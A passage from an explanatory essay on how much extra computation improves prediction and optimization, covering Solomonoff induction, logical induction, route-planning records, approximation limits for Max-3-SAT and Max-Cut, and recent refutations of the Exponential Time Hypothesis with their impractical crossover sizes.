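Neural networks avoid the enormous constants by giving up the guarantee. Training adjusts the numbers in one large program until it predicts the data well, instead of trying every program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov point out the connection with language models, which are trained by searching for the numbers that make the training text most probable.

*Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) describes a direct test in which researchers trained networks on the outputs of randomly generated programs. Larger networks predicted better, and what large networks learned transferred to other tasks. Large networks also reached optimal performance on sources where the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The paper includes a theoretical analysis in which training converges to Solomonoff induction in the limit. These results are good evidence that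 networks can learn general methods of prediction, but they don't bound how far a particular network is from the ideal.

*Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) found partial support for the idea that transformers, the networks behind most language models, approximate Solomonoff induction, but reported that computational limits complicate the comparison. One such limit is that a transformer's design fixes roughly how much it computes for each token, or piece of text. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that a network with N adjustable numbers uses about 2N arithmetic operations per token. Solomonoff's sum includes programs that compute for far longer than that before printing the next symbol.

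Young raises another difficulty, which is that Solomonoff induction predicts the continuation of one sequence, while a language model learns from many separate texts. His version of the method keeps weights over universal machines and updates them with each text. Its average error, relative to that of the true source, falls to zero as the number of texts grows.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

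An agent can also be uncertain about facts that follow from what it already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) compares an unseen coin toss with the question of whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. No amount of thinking reveals how the coin landed, but anyone can calculate the digit.

Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of uncertainty. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A true statement about a digit of pi follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so someone who is certain of the axioms must also be certain of the digit, even before calculating it.

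Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and simple programs called traders buy and sell these shares. Each day the algorithm combines a growing collection of traders into one and sets prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. As a result, no trader that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

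This condition forces every price to settle, because if a price rose and fell forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. If the late digits of pi have no pattern that a fast program can find, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The algorithm can also learn to give statements of a certain type high prices long before it could prove each one.

Each day's prices are computable, unlike the predictions of Solomonoff induction, but no program can calculate how long the prices take to become accurate. Suppose a program could take any statement and any threshold below $1, and calculate a deadline after which the statement's price would stay above the threshold if the statement were provable. One could then test any statement by running two searches side by side. The first would look for a proof. The second would look for a price still below its threshold after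 the deadline, which would show that no proof exists. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no program can determine for every statement whether it has a proof, so no program can calculate these deadlines.

Garrabrant and colleagues call their logical induction algorithm "ultimately impractical" and say that it uses resources inefficiently. They also note that refining beliefs about logic never ends, because more thinking can always establish more facts. The algorithm does not select which questions to work on.

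### What computation can add to data

Suppose a coin may be loaded and nobody knows by how much. If it is nearly fair, the share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.05 after 100 tosses and by about 0.005 after 10,000. Calculating the share takes almost no time, and a faster computer cannot make the estimate more accurate without more tosses. Even someone who knows the true probability cannot predict the next toss with certainty.

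A pseudorandom generator is the opposite case. This program stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long series of bits that look random. If the seed has 256 bits, a few hundred bits of output usually contain enough information to identify it, and anyone who finds it can predict every later bit. But there are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds, and if the generator is secure, no fast program predicts the next bit noticeably better than guessing. Testing a billion billion seeds will almost certainly achieve nothing, so prediction doesn't improve gradually with more computation.

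*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) surveys the consequences for fast versions of Solomonoff induction. Kolmogorov complexity places no limit on how long the shortest program may run. Adding a time limit makes it computable, but whether a fast method can calculate it is an open question, closely tied to whether secure cryptography exists. If secure cryptography does exist, no fast method can learn to predict every sequence that a fast program can generate.

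Finzi and colleagues measure how much a learner with limited computation can extract from data. For a given time limit, they look for the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the number of bits needed to specify the data with its help. They call the program's length "epiplexity", a measure of the structure that the learner can find. The remaining bits are the part that looks random within the time limit. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has almost no epiplexity for a fast learner, although a learner with unlimited time could reduce the output to the generator and its seed.

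Allowing more computation time either shortens the best total description or leaves its length unchanged. But the average description length can't fall below the Shannon entropy of the source, the average number of bits that the source's randomness requires. This limits what computation can extract, and for a fair coin a learner reaches that limit immediately.

At the other extreme, computation can supply nearly all of an agent's knowledge. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, used no records of human games. The games' rules and the training method are short, so the trained network contains little information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Yet the network is large and plays better than any human. The rules already determine the best moves, but training supplied knowledge that a player with limited time could not derive from the rules during a game.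 *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) applies the idea to markets, where a risk model can learn something useful from a simulated crisis even though the simulator contains no new observations.

According to Finzi and colleagues, the structure that a learner can find in a typical dataset is orders of magnitude smaller than the part that looks random. A longer calculation might reveal more structure in that part, and no general method can rule this out. Gregory Chaitin proved in 1974 that any fixed system of axioms has a limit, often no more than a few thousand bits, above which it cannot prove the Kolmogorov complexity of any particular string. Nearly all long strings have a complexity above that limit. An agent with a large dataset can therefore always keep looking for a much shorter description, because even if none exists, the agent cannot prove it.

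## Route planning: a hard problem with very good approximations

Finding the best route is NP-hard, but a planner can often calculate how far a route is from the best, and sometimes prove that no better one exists. The planner can then state, in kilometres or dollars, what further computation could save. By contrast, someone looking for the shortest description of a dataset usually cannot tell how much shorter it could be.

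In the travelling salesman problem, the input is a list of cities with the distance between each pair. The goal is the shortest tour, a round trip that visits every city once. Garey and Johnson (1979), in *Computers and Intractability*, give an example with four cities:

| | City 2 | City 3 | City 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| City 2 | | 6 | 9 |
| City 3 | | | 3 |

There are three possible tours if direction and starting point are ignored. The order 1-2-4-3 has length 27, 1-2-3-4 has length 28, and 1-3-2-4 has length 29. An exact method must return the first, but an approximate method may return the second, which is 3.7% longer.

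For n cities, the number of tours is half the product of all whole numbers up to n − 1. Ten cities have 181,440 tours and 22 cities have about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. With 1,000 cities, checking every tour is impossible in practice. Even if every electron in the universe were a supercomputer running for the universe's lifetime, together they would check only a tiny fraction of the tours, according to Princeton University's *Intractability*.

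A better exact method works with sets of cities. For each set, and each city in it, the method finds the shortest path that starts at home, visits the whole set and ends at that city. It can discard the longer paths, because the best way to continue doesn't depend on the order of the earlier stops. With n cities there are about 2ⁿ sets, so the method takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. According to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, no known method that works on every input does much better. The 3-SAT algorithms of October 2026 don't help, because translating a route problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

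### What a machine 1,000 times faster buys

Suppose a company replaces a computer that performs a billion steps per second with one that performs a trillion. The largest input that each can handle in one second depends on the method:

| Steps for input size n | Old machine | New machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1,000 times the size |
| n² | 32,000 | 1 million | about 32 times the size |
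| 2ⁿ | 30 | 40 | about 10 more |

Waiting longer has the same effect as buying a faster machine. A table from the University of Maryland shows that if an algorithm takes 2ⁿ steps, running the old machine for a year instead of a second raises the largest n it can handle only from 30 to 55.

Robert J. Marks uses the last row to argue that speed hardly matters. In Mind Matters' *Moore or Less*, he imagines a computer that needs a year to search every combination of 100,000 bits. A computer twice as fast could search 100,001 bits in a year, and one a trillion times as fast could search 100,040. Marks concludes that faster computers help AI only marginally wherever it relies on search, which he says includes training neural networks. Others make the same point with the traveling salesman problem, where doubling the computer's speed would raise the limit from 1,000 cities to 1,001.

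The arithmetic is correct for a search that tries every combination. But the number of combinations of 100,000 bits has more than 30,000 digits, so no physical computer could try them all in a year. Any computer that solves a problem of that size must use another method, and the arithmetic doesn't apply to that method.

People easily mistake the slowness of one method for the difficulty of the problem. According to the University of Waterloo's *UK49687*, the Washington Post reported in February 2018 that a computer would need at least 1,000 years to find the best route through 22 points. Checking all 2.6 × 10¹⁹ tours at a billion per second would take about 800 years, but the method based on sets of cities would take a few seconds.

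Concorde, a program by William Cook of the University of Waterloo and three colleagues, took under half a second on a desktop computer to find the shortest tour of 100 stars and prove that it was the shortest, according to the university's *100 stars*. A method that needed 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Concorde isn't guaranteed to be this fast on every input, but most people who need a route aren't dealing with the worst case.

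Route planning is NP-hard, but small problems can be easy to solve even by checking every route. The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* argues that everyday planning will remain hard even for a superhuman AI, and gives the example of driving to eight errands around town. But there are only 20,160 possible round trips from home, and a phone can compare them all in a moment.

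### How programs find good routes

Most programs that look for short tours start with a rough one and improve it. The simplest improvement removes two links, which leaves two paths, and joins the paths the other way round. In the four-city example, a program could start with the tour of length 28, remove the links 2–3 and 4–1, and add 2–4 and 3–1. The removed links total 15 and the new ones 14, so the tour shrinks to 27. The program repeats such swaps until no swap shortens the tour.

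Even this simple method is effective. *tsplib heuristic tsp solver*, by the company K-Dense, tested it on standard maps. Swapping links reduced the excess over the shortest tour from about 20% to 2.8% for 51 cities, and from about 28% to 7.2% for 1,002 cities. The time spent swapping grew roughly as the number of cities to the power 3.1. At that rate, a machine 1,000 times faster could improve tours with about nine times as many cities in the same time.

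The method stops when no single swap helps, even if a combination of swaps would. Stronger programs therefore exchange longer chains of links and combine the best parts of several tours. One is LKH, by Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University. In December 2024 Cook sent Helsgaun the walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour Helsgaun had a tour that was about 0.09% too long, and the next day he merged 47 tours into one that turned out to be the shortest possible. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, proving this took about two more months.

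### How a program proves that a route is good

A planner needs a lower bound, a length that no tour can be shorter than, to find out how much improvement is left. In the four-city example, every tour uses two links at each city. The two shortest links total 14 at city 1, 15 at city 2, 8 at city 3 and 12 at city 4, so adding up any tour's links city by city gives at least 49. This counts each link twice, once from each end, so every tour is at least 24.5 long.

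Linear programming, a method of minimizing a total under simple numerical rules, gives stronger bounds. Each link gets a value between 0 and 1, fractions included, and the values at each city must add up to 2. For any group that doesn't include every city, the values of the links leading out of the group must add up to at least 2, because a tour has to leave the group and come back. Every tour satisfies these rules, so the minimum length under them cannot exceed the length of the shortest tour. In the four-city example the minimum is 27, which proves that the tour of length 27 is the shortest.

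On larger maps, the minimum usually involves fractions of links and is therefore not a tour. The program then looks for another rule that every tour obeys but this fractional solution breaks. Adding such a rule, known as a cutting plane, can raise the lower bound. When further rules help too little, the program chooses a link and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It discards a group once the group's lower bound shows that no tour in it beats the best found so far. When no groups remain, the program has proved that no tour is shorter than its best. This method is called branch and cut.

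The Waterloo team has used branch and cut on five large maps. A processor-year is one processor core working for a year.

| Map | Year solved | Groups of tours examined | Processor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 US historic sites | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 |
| 49,687 UK pubs | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 |
| 57,912 Dutch monuments | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 |
| 40,426 Japanese stores | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 |
| 81,998 Korean bars | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 |

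Faster processors may explain part of the fall in computing time, but they cannot explain why the number of groups fell so far. For the Korean map, the team spent longer looking for cutting planes and compared 16 ways of making each split before choosing one. Cook says the team may also have been lucky with this map, but it cannot run enough trials to find out.

### The records

A University of Waterloo list shows that the largest nontrivial problem solved exactly grew from 49 cities in 1954 to 318 in 1980 and 85,900 in 2006. The 85,900-city solution took about 136 processor-years. *Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) presents a proof that another computer could check in 569 hours. LKH had already found a tour of the optimal length, and the lower bound showed that this tour was within 0.0007% of the best even before the problem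 was split into subproblems.

The current record is arguably a tour of 109,399 stars, which took 128 processor-days according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. The tour of UK pubs has fewer than half as many points but took about 700 times as much computing time. The same team solved a larger map of 119,614 stars, but it is really two separate problems because 10,215 of the stars lie on a distant sphere.

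A route can be proved optimal long after it is found. According to the University of Waterloo's *LAP7454*, Helsgaun found a tour of 7,454 cities in 2003, and in 2017 Concorde took less than six hours to prove it optimal. Anyone who used the tour in between already had the best route without knowing it.

The best-known approximate solution is for a world map of 1,904,711 cities. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* lists the successive records, of which these are a selection:

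| Date of record | Length of tour (km) | Saved since previous row (km) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2003 | 7,518,426 | |
| September 2003 | 7,517,286 | 1,140 |
| November 2008 | 7,515,948 | 1,338 |
| October 2011 | 7,515,778 | 169 |
| February 2021 | 7,515,756 | 22 |
| October 2025 | 7,515,756 | 0.044 |

The latest record, by Yuichi Nagata, saved 44 metres. All the searching since September 2003 has shortened the tour by about 0.02%. The gains have become tiny, though these figures don't show exactly how much the extra computation helped, because the list doesn't include computing times and search methods improved along with the machines.

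The best lower bound, which Concorde established in June 2007, puts the current tour within 0.0471% of the shortest. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives a gap of 0.0474% and dates it to 2007, but that figure combines the 2007 bound with a tour from October 2011. In June 2007 the gap was about 0.067%.

Much of the remaining gap may come from the lower bound rather than the tour. Cook and Helsgaun spent about two years improving a tour of 2,079,471 stars and two and a half years raising its lower bound. According to the University of Waterloo's *gaia2079471*, this tour is within 0.00074% of the shortest. That gap is about one-sixtieth of the world tour's, even though the star map has more points. The team's tour of 1.33 billion stars is within 0.38% of the shortest, and the University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* attributes most of that gap to the lower bound.

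### Guarantees for every map

These results are for particular maps. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov independently found a fast method whose tour is never more than 3/2 times as long as the shortest. It applies whenever a direct trip is no longer than a detour, and has three steps:

1. Connect all the cities with the shortest possible network. This network is no longer than the shortest tour, because removing one link from a tour leaves a network that still connects every city.
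2. Find the cities with an odd number of links and pair them up, using extra links of the smallest total length. A tour of these cities alone is no longer than the full tour, and taking every second link of it gives two possible pairings. The shorter pairing is at most half as long as the shortest tour.
3. Every city now has an even number of links, so a traveller can use each link exactly once and return home. Skipping cities already visited turns this walk into a tour.

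For more than forty years, the best approximation method for general maps guaranteed a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one. Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan then reduced this ratio by a little more than 10⁻³⁶, and later work increased the reduction to about 10⁻³⁴, according to *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026). If the shortest tour costs $1 billion, a reduction of 10⁻³⁴ lowers the guaranteed maximum cost by 10⁻²⁵ dollars. The result matters because it proved that 3/2 was not the limit.

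Gupta and colleagues made a larger improvement for maps where distance means the number of links between two points, reducing the ratio from 7/5 (1.4) to 89/64 (about 1.391). For general maps, guaranteeing a ratio below 123/122 is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a tour within 0.8% of the shortest on every map. The world tour is much closer than that to the shortest, which is consistent with the limit because the limit comes from specially constructed maps.

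In the 1990s Sanjeev Arora described a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour for points in a plane with straight-line distances. It divides the map into smaller and smaller squares and lets the tour cross their edges only at certain points. More crossing points give a better tour but take more time. For n points and a permitted error e, the number of steps grows as n multiplied by a power of log n, and that power is proportional to 1/e. For 1,000 points, log₂ n is about 10. If the power were exactly 1/e, a permitted error of 10% would multiply the work by about 10¹⁰, and an error of 1% would multiply it by about 10¹⁰⁰. The computation soon becomes impossible as the permitted error shrinks, so planners rely on programs like LKH that have no comparable guarantee.

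### What the last fraction of a per cent is worth

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on its routes, and the cost is proportional to distance. The table shows the most the company could save by switching to the shortest tours, for several of the gaps above. The gaps come from different maps, so the amounts only indicate the scale.

| Excess over the shortest tour | Where the figure comes from | Largest possible saving per year |
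|---|---|---|
| 27.8% | rough tour of 1,002 cities | $218 million |
| 7.2% | same map after swapping links | $67 million |
| 0.09% | Korean bars after an hour | $900,000 |
| 0.0474% | world tour in 2011 | $474,000 |
| 0.00074% | two million stars | $7,400 |

The 44 metres that Nagata saved would be worth about $6 a year to this company. Removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency, which *Complexity no Bar to AI* describes as a major advantage for a shipping company, would be worth $10–20 million. Good programs can already remove nearly all of that inefficiency from a single route with known distances. If a company still wastes 1–2%, a shortage of computing power is a less likely cause than a poor program, inaccurate distances or a more complicated problem.

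The computation can be cheap compared with the saving. At an assumed price of 5 cents per processor-hour, 44 processor-years cost about $19,000. But most of that computation for the Korean map went into proving that the tour was the shortest possible, which didn't shorten it. The proof also took months, and a delivery company needs its routes by the next day.

### Larger and different problems

A company with nearly perfect routes can still use a faster computer on a harder version of the problem, which includes dividing customers among vehicles and meeting delivery times. It is unlikely to need the computer for more stops on one route, since no delivery company sends one vehicle to a billion places. Even small problems of this harder kind leave room for improvement. On 25 November 2026, CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026), a record of the best known solutions to such problems, reported five better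 solutions for fleets with delivery times. The names of the problems suggest that they have between about 170 and 880 locations. Some of these improvements may be as tiny as those to the world tour, but they were found on problems far smaller than its two million cities.

Amazon's Last Mile Routing Research Challenge shows that a different problem may need better information more than faster computers. Cook and his colleagues won $100,000 in the contest, according to the University of Waterloo's *Traveling Salesman Problem*. Amazon asked for routes like those that experienced drivers choose, which are often not the shortest, because drivers know about parking, traffic and access. Entrants had to learn these preferences from records of past routes. A faster computer with only a table of distances would have come closer to the shortest route, which was not what Amazon had asked for.

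Speed matters more when plans have to change during the day. If planning takes ten hours, a company can do it overnight but cannot respond to an order that arrives at noon. A machine 1,000 times faster would finish in 36 seconds and could include the new order while the vans are still on the road. This benefit doesn't appear in the table of savings, which assumes that every stop is known in advance. But if new orders arrive every five minutes, reducing the planning time from 36 seconds to a thousandth of a second changes very little.

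Computation is also useful when travel times are uncertain. A planner can test each route against many simulated days of traffic and choose the one with the lowest average time. If a route's travel time typically varies by 20 minutes from day to day, 100 simulated days estimate the average to within about 2 minutes, and 10,000 to within about 12 seconds, so a hundred times the computation reduces the error tenfold. But if the traffic model is wrong by 5 minutes, more simulated days won't correct it, and the company would gain more from recording how long its vans actually take.

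## Satisfiability and Max-Cut: where approximation meets a proven limit

For points in a plane, a route planner that takes more time can guarantee a tour as close to the shortest as anyone wants. But for many other NP-hard problems, a fairly simple method reaches a certain approximation ratio, and no polynomial-time method can guarantee a noticeably better one unless P = NP.

### Seven clauses out of eight

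In 3-SAT, the input is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Each clause contains three different variables, and it is satisfied unless all three of its parts are false. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to every variable satisfies all the clauses. In Max-3-SAT, the goal is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible.

Setting each variable by a coin toss satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average, because the three variables in a clause have eight possible settings and only one of them breaks the clause. A program can guarantee at least 7/8 by setting the variables one at a time. For each value of the next variable, it calculates how many clauses would hold on average if the remaining variables were random, and it picks the value with the higher average. This average starts at 7/8 of the clauses and never falls, and once every variable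 is set, it equals the number of satisfied clauses.

For some formulas, no assignment satisfies more than 7/8 of the clauses. Three variables give eight possible clauses, because each variable can appear with or without "not", and every assignment breaks exactly one of the eight. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that satisfying any fixed share above 7/8 is NP-hard even for formulas that some assignment satisfies completely.

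His proof uses a format for written proofs of statements such as "this puzzle has a solution". A checker picks three bits of the written proof at random and accepts if at least one has the right value. A correct proof always passes, but if the statement is false, every attempted proof fails almost 1/8 of the possible checks. Each check is a clause in three variables, so the full list of checks is a 3-SAT formula. If the statement is true, some assignment satisfies every clause, and if it is false, no assignment satisfies more than, say, 87.6%. A polynomial-time method that satisfied 88% of the clauses in every satisfiable formula would distinguish the two cases, and could therefore be used to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

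If P and NP differ, increasing the number of steps a method can take from n² to n¹⁰⁰ leaves the best possible guarantee at 7/8.

### Cutting a network in two

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A teacher faces this problem when splitting pupils between two classrooms to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Each pupil is a point, and each quarrelling pair is joined by a link.

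A random division cuts half the links on average, and for about twenty years nobody could guarantee much more. In 1994 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a much better method:

1. Represent each point by an arrow of length 1 from a common centre, in as many dimensions as there are points. If the arrows of two linked points form an angle θ, the link scores (1 − cos θ)/2. The score is 0 if the arrows coincide and 1 if they are opposite.
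2. Find the arrows with the highest total score. Semidefinite programming, a relative of linear programming, does this in polynomial time to any desired precision.
3. Slice the space in two at random through the centre. The arrows on each side form one group.

No division can cut more links than the total score of the best arrows. Any division can be represented by arrows pointing in two opposite directions, with a total score equal to the number of links cut, and the best arrows have a total score at least as high.

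For five points in a ring, each linked to the next, the best arrows lie in a plane, with 144° between the arrows of linked points. Each link scores about 0.905, for a total of 4.52. This total is the method's upper limit on how many links any division can cut, so no division cuts all five. Any line through the centre separates four of the five linked pairs, so the method finds a division that cuts four links, which is the maximum.

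The chance that a random slice cuts a link is the angle divided by 180°. Comparing this chance with the link's score gives the general guarantee.

| Angle between arrows | Score | Chance of a cut | Chance divided by score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 120° | 0.750 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
| 134° | 0.847 | 0.744 | 0.879 |
| 144° | 0.905 | 0.800 | 0.884 |
| 180° | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

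The last column never falls below about 0.878, whatever the angle. The expected number of links cut is therefore at least 0.878 times the total score, which makes it at least 0.878 times the best possible. Håstad's work implied that achieving a ratio above 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard. Until 2026, it remained open whether a fast method could reach a ratio between 0.878 and 0.941.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

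In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would settle this question and many like it. In a unique game, each variable takes one of a fixed number of values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. If the values are the digits 0 to 9, a constraint might be "y is three more than x", counting 0 as the digit after 9.

If all the constraints are compatible, the problem is easy. A program picks a digit for one variable and works out the variables connected to it, trying at most ten digits. If 1% of the constraints are wrong, this method fails, because an error from one wrong constraint carries over to every value worked out from it. Khot conjectured that, with enough possible values for each variable, it would be NP-hard to distinguish games in which some assignment satisfies 99% of the constraints from games in which none satisfies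 even 1%. The same would hold for any percentages closer to 100 and 0.

By 2005 researchers had shown that if the conjecture is true, 0.878 is the best possible ratio for Max-Cut. In 2008 Prasad Raghavendra extended this result to every problem of satisfying as many constraints as possible, where each constraint involves a limited number of variables and each variable has a limited number of values. If the conjecture is true, a basic form of semidefinite programming gives the best ratio that any polynomial-time method can guarantee for each of these problems.

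An internal OpenAI model proved the conjecture, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 with a version in Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that many specialists had doubted the conjecture. Beating semidefinite programming even slightly is now proven to be NP-hard for this wide class of problems.

The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) also lists proofs for several problems, and these proofs don't depend on the conjecture. One shows that guaranteeing any ratio above 0.878 for Max-Cut is NP-hard. Another shows that guaranteeing any fixed ratio below the simple rule's 2 is NP-hard for the street-camera problem, which computer scientists call Vertex Cover. Unless P = NP, decades of further computing could not noticeably improve on the guarantee that a few lines of code achieve.

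The choice of measure matters here too. Suppose the best division of a network cuts 999 of its 1,000 links. The Goemans-Williamson method then cuts at least 979 on average, which is 98% of the best. But it may leave about 20 links uncut where the best division leaves one, which might disappoint a teacher who counts the remaining quarrels. According to the same collection, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the number of uncut links stays within any fixed multiple, such as 10 or 100, of the smallest possible number.

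All these limits assume that P and NP differ, and they apply only to polynomial-time methods on the hardest inputs. On an ordinary network, a program can try thousands of random slices, keep the best division and improve it by moving single points, and the total score shows how much improvement could remain. Methods that run longer can also exceed these limits on the hardest inputs. In 2010 Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak and David Steurer described a method for unique games that satisfies a large share of the constraints whenever nearly all of them are compatible. It takes more than polynomial time but far less than exponential. A program with enough time to try every assignment can find the exact answer.

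### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

How much longer an exact answer to 3-SAT must take is a separate question. Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) explains that a 1985 branching method by Burkhard Monien and Ewald Speckenmeyer takes about 1.618ⁿ. Later methods reduced the base further. The table ignores smaller factors in the running times.

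| Method | Steps | Variables within a trillion steps | Variables added by ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying every assignment | 2ⁿ | 40 | 3.3 |
| Monien and Speckenmeyer | 1.618ⁿ | 57 | 4.8 |
| Best earlier method without randomness | 1.328ⁿ | 97 | 8.1 |

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that the base in the exponential running time for 3-SAT cannot come arbitrarily close to 1. If the hypothesis is true, every 3-SAT algorithm needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above zero. Ten times the computation would then add at most a fixed number of variables to the hardest formulas an algorithm could solve. Under a stronger version of the hypothesis, the base approaches 2 as clauses get longer.

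The algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026 refute both versions. They take about 2ᴱ steps, where E is at most a constant multiple of n × log log n / √(log n). They also count the satisfying assignments, which is a harder problem, as Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states. Divided by n, the exponent E eventually falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the constant set to 1, it is:

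| Variables n | Exponent E |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.05n |
| 1 million | 0.97n |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.46n |
| 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.20n |

For 1,000 variables, the formula gives more steps than trying every assignment. For a million, it gives about 2⁹⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is as unachievable as the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ needed to try every assignment. The best earlier method has an exponent of about 0.41n, and the formula's exponent falls below that only beyond about 10¹⁴² variables, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

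### When the new algorithms would start to help

The real constants are much larger than 1. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, credits Anthropic with the figure of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables before its algorithm beats trying every assignment. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, cites a smaller figure from Anthropic's paper, which counts clauses instead of variables. By that figure, the paper's bound is an improvement only for formulas with more than about 10²⁴⁰⁸ clauses (a base-2 logarithm above 8,000).

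The larger figure may come from a different calculation. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin estimates that the published algorithm would overtake the best earlier methods at about 10¹⁰¹⁹² clauses. Majdoddin's improvements reduce this to about 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, where clauses may far outnumber variables, the estimate for the published algorithm is 2^(2.2 trillion) variables.

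OpenAI's algorithm needs even larger inputs. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the settings in OpenAI's paper that the main version tries every assignment when there are fewer than 2 to the power of 10 billion variables. A second version tries every assignment below 2 to the power of 131,071 variables and clauses. Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, gives a far higher threshold, but that figure came from ChatGPT.

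Recht sees the result as a sign that complexity theory no longer reflects practical computing. When Jack Edmonds proposed defining a "good" algorithm mathematically in 1965, he warned that a rigid criterion could hold back useful methods that did not meet it. Recht's criticism applies well to headlines about a breakthrough in solving 3-SAT, since nobody will ever run these algorithms on an input large enough to benefit. It is weaker against the theory, because the hypothesis was a claim about unlimited input sizes, and researchers had based hundreds of other results on it.

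Simpler proofs soon followed. John D. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that one of them, by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, is self-contained and 18 pages long. A simpler proof makes the result easier to understand, but it doesn't make the algorithm practical.

### What remains hard

The new algorithms do not contradict an older, weaker conjecture. In 1990 Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed that no algorithm solves satisfiability in a time whose exponent is nᶜ, where n is the input length and c is a fixed number below 1, such as 0.99. The new exponent is smaller than n but eventually larger than n⁰·⁹⁹.

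*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis still hold under this older conjecture, with a slightly smaller exponent. One of these results is that, if the conjecture is true, there is a fixed ratio below 1 that no method can guarantee for Max-3-SAT in much less than exponential time. More computation can produce better answers on the worst formulas, but the required increase is enormous.

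The new algorithms speed up some other problems in theory. An exact solution to the camera problem no longer requires exponential time, according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026). But if the cameras must form a connected network, the known translation into 3-SAT needs about n log n variables, which gives the new formula an exponent larger than n and removes the advantage. Translation causes the same difficulty for Subset Sum (choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total) as for the travelling salesman problem. Fortnow and Gasarch's blog explains that speeding up every NP problem this way would require a far faster 3-SAT algorithm.

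### How working solvers handle millions of variables

Engineers routinely solve satisfiability problems with programs whose running time is exponential in the worst case. Chip designers, for instance, use them to check whether any input could make a circuit give the wrong output. *getting some algorithmic sat isfaction* (2024) describes practical problems with millions of variables and reports that better algorithms sped up solvers by orders of magnitude over about two decades.

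Most of these solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which dates from the 1990s:

1. Choose a variable and guess its value.
2. Work out the consequences. If all parts of a clause but one are false, the last part must be true.
3. If a clause fails, trace which guesses caused the failure and add a new clause that forbids the combination.
4. Undo guesses back to the point where the new clause forces a value, and continue from there.

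Suppose a formula contains the clauses "not A or not B or C" and "not A or not B or not C". The solver guesses that A is true, makes fifty unrelated guesses, and then guesses that B is true. The first clause now forces C to be true, which makes the second clause fail. The solver adds the clause "not A or not B", skips back over the fifty unrelated guesses and sets B to false. It will never again try an assignment where A and B are both true, which rules out a quarter of all assignments. If a clause fails when no guesses are left to undo, the solver has proved that no assignment works.

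Clause learning succeeds when a few short learned clauses eliminate most of the search, which happens often in formulas that describe circuits or software. It can fail on much smaller formulas. For example, the claim that 21 letters fit into 20 pigeonholes with no two in the same hole is obviously false, and as a formula it has only 420 variables, one for each pair of letter and hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the form of reasoning behind clause learning needs exponentially many steps to refute such claims as the number of holes grows. A faster computer could therefore handle only a few more pigeonholes, while a solver with a rule for counting can settle the question at any size.

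On Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, Fortnow predicts that any version of the new 3-SAT algorithms "will never beat" CDCL in practice. The calculated thresholds support this prediction. Majdoddin also proved, within a simplified cost model, that no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can improve on earlier methods for general 3-SAT below about 10¹⁸⁰⁶ variables. An algorithm with a different design might avoid this limit, but nobody has found one.

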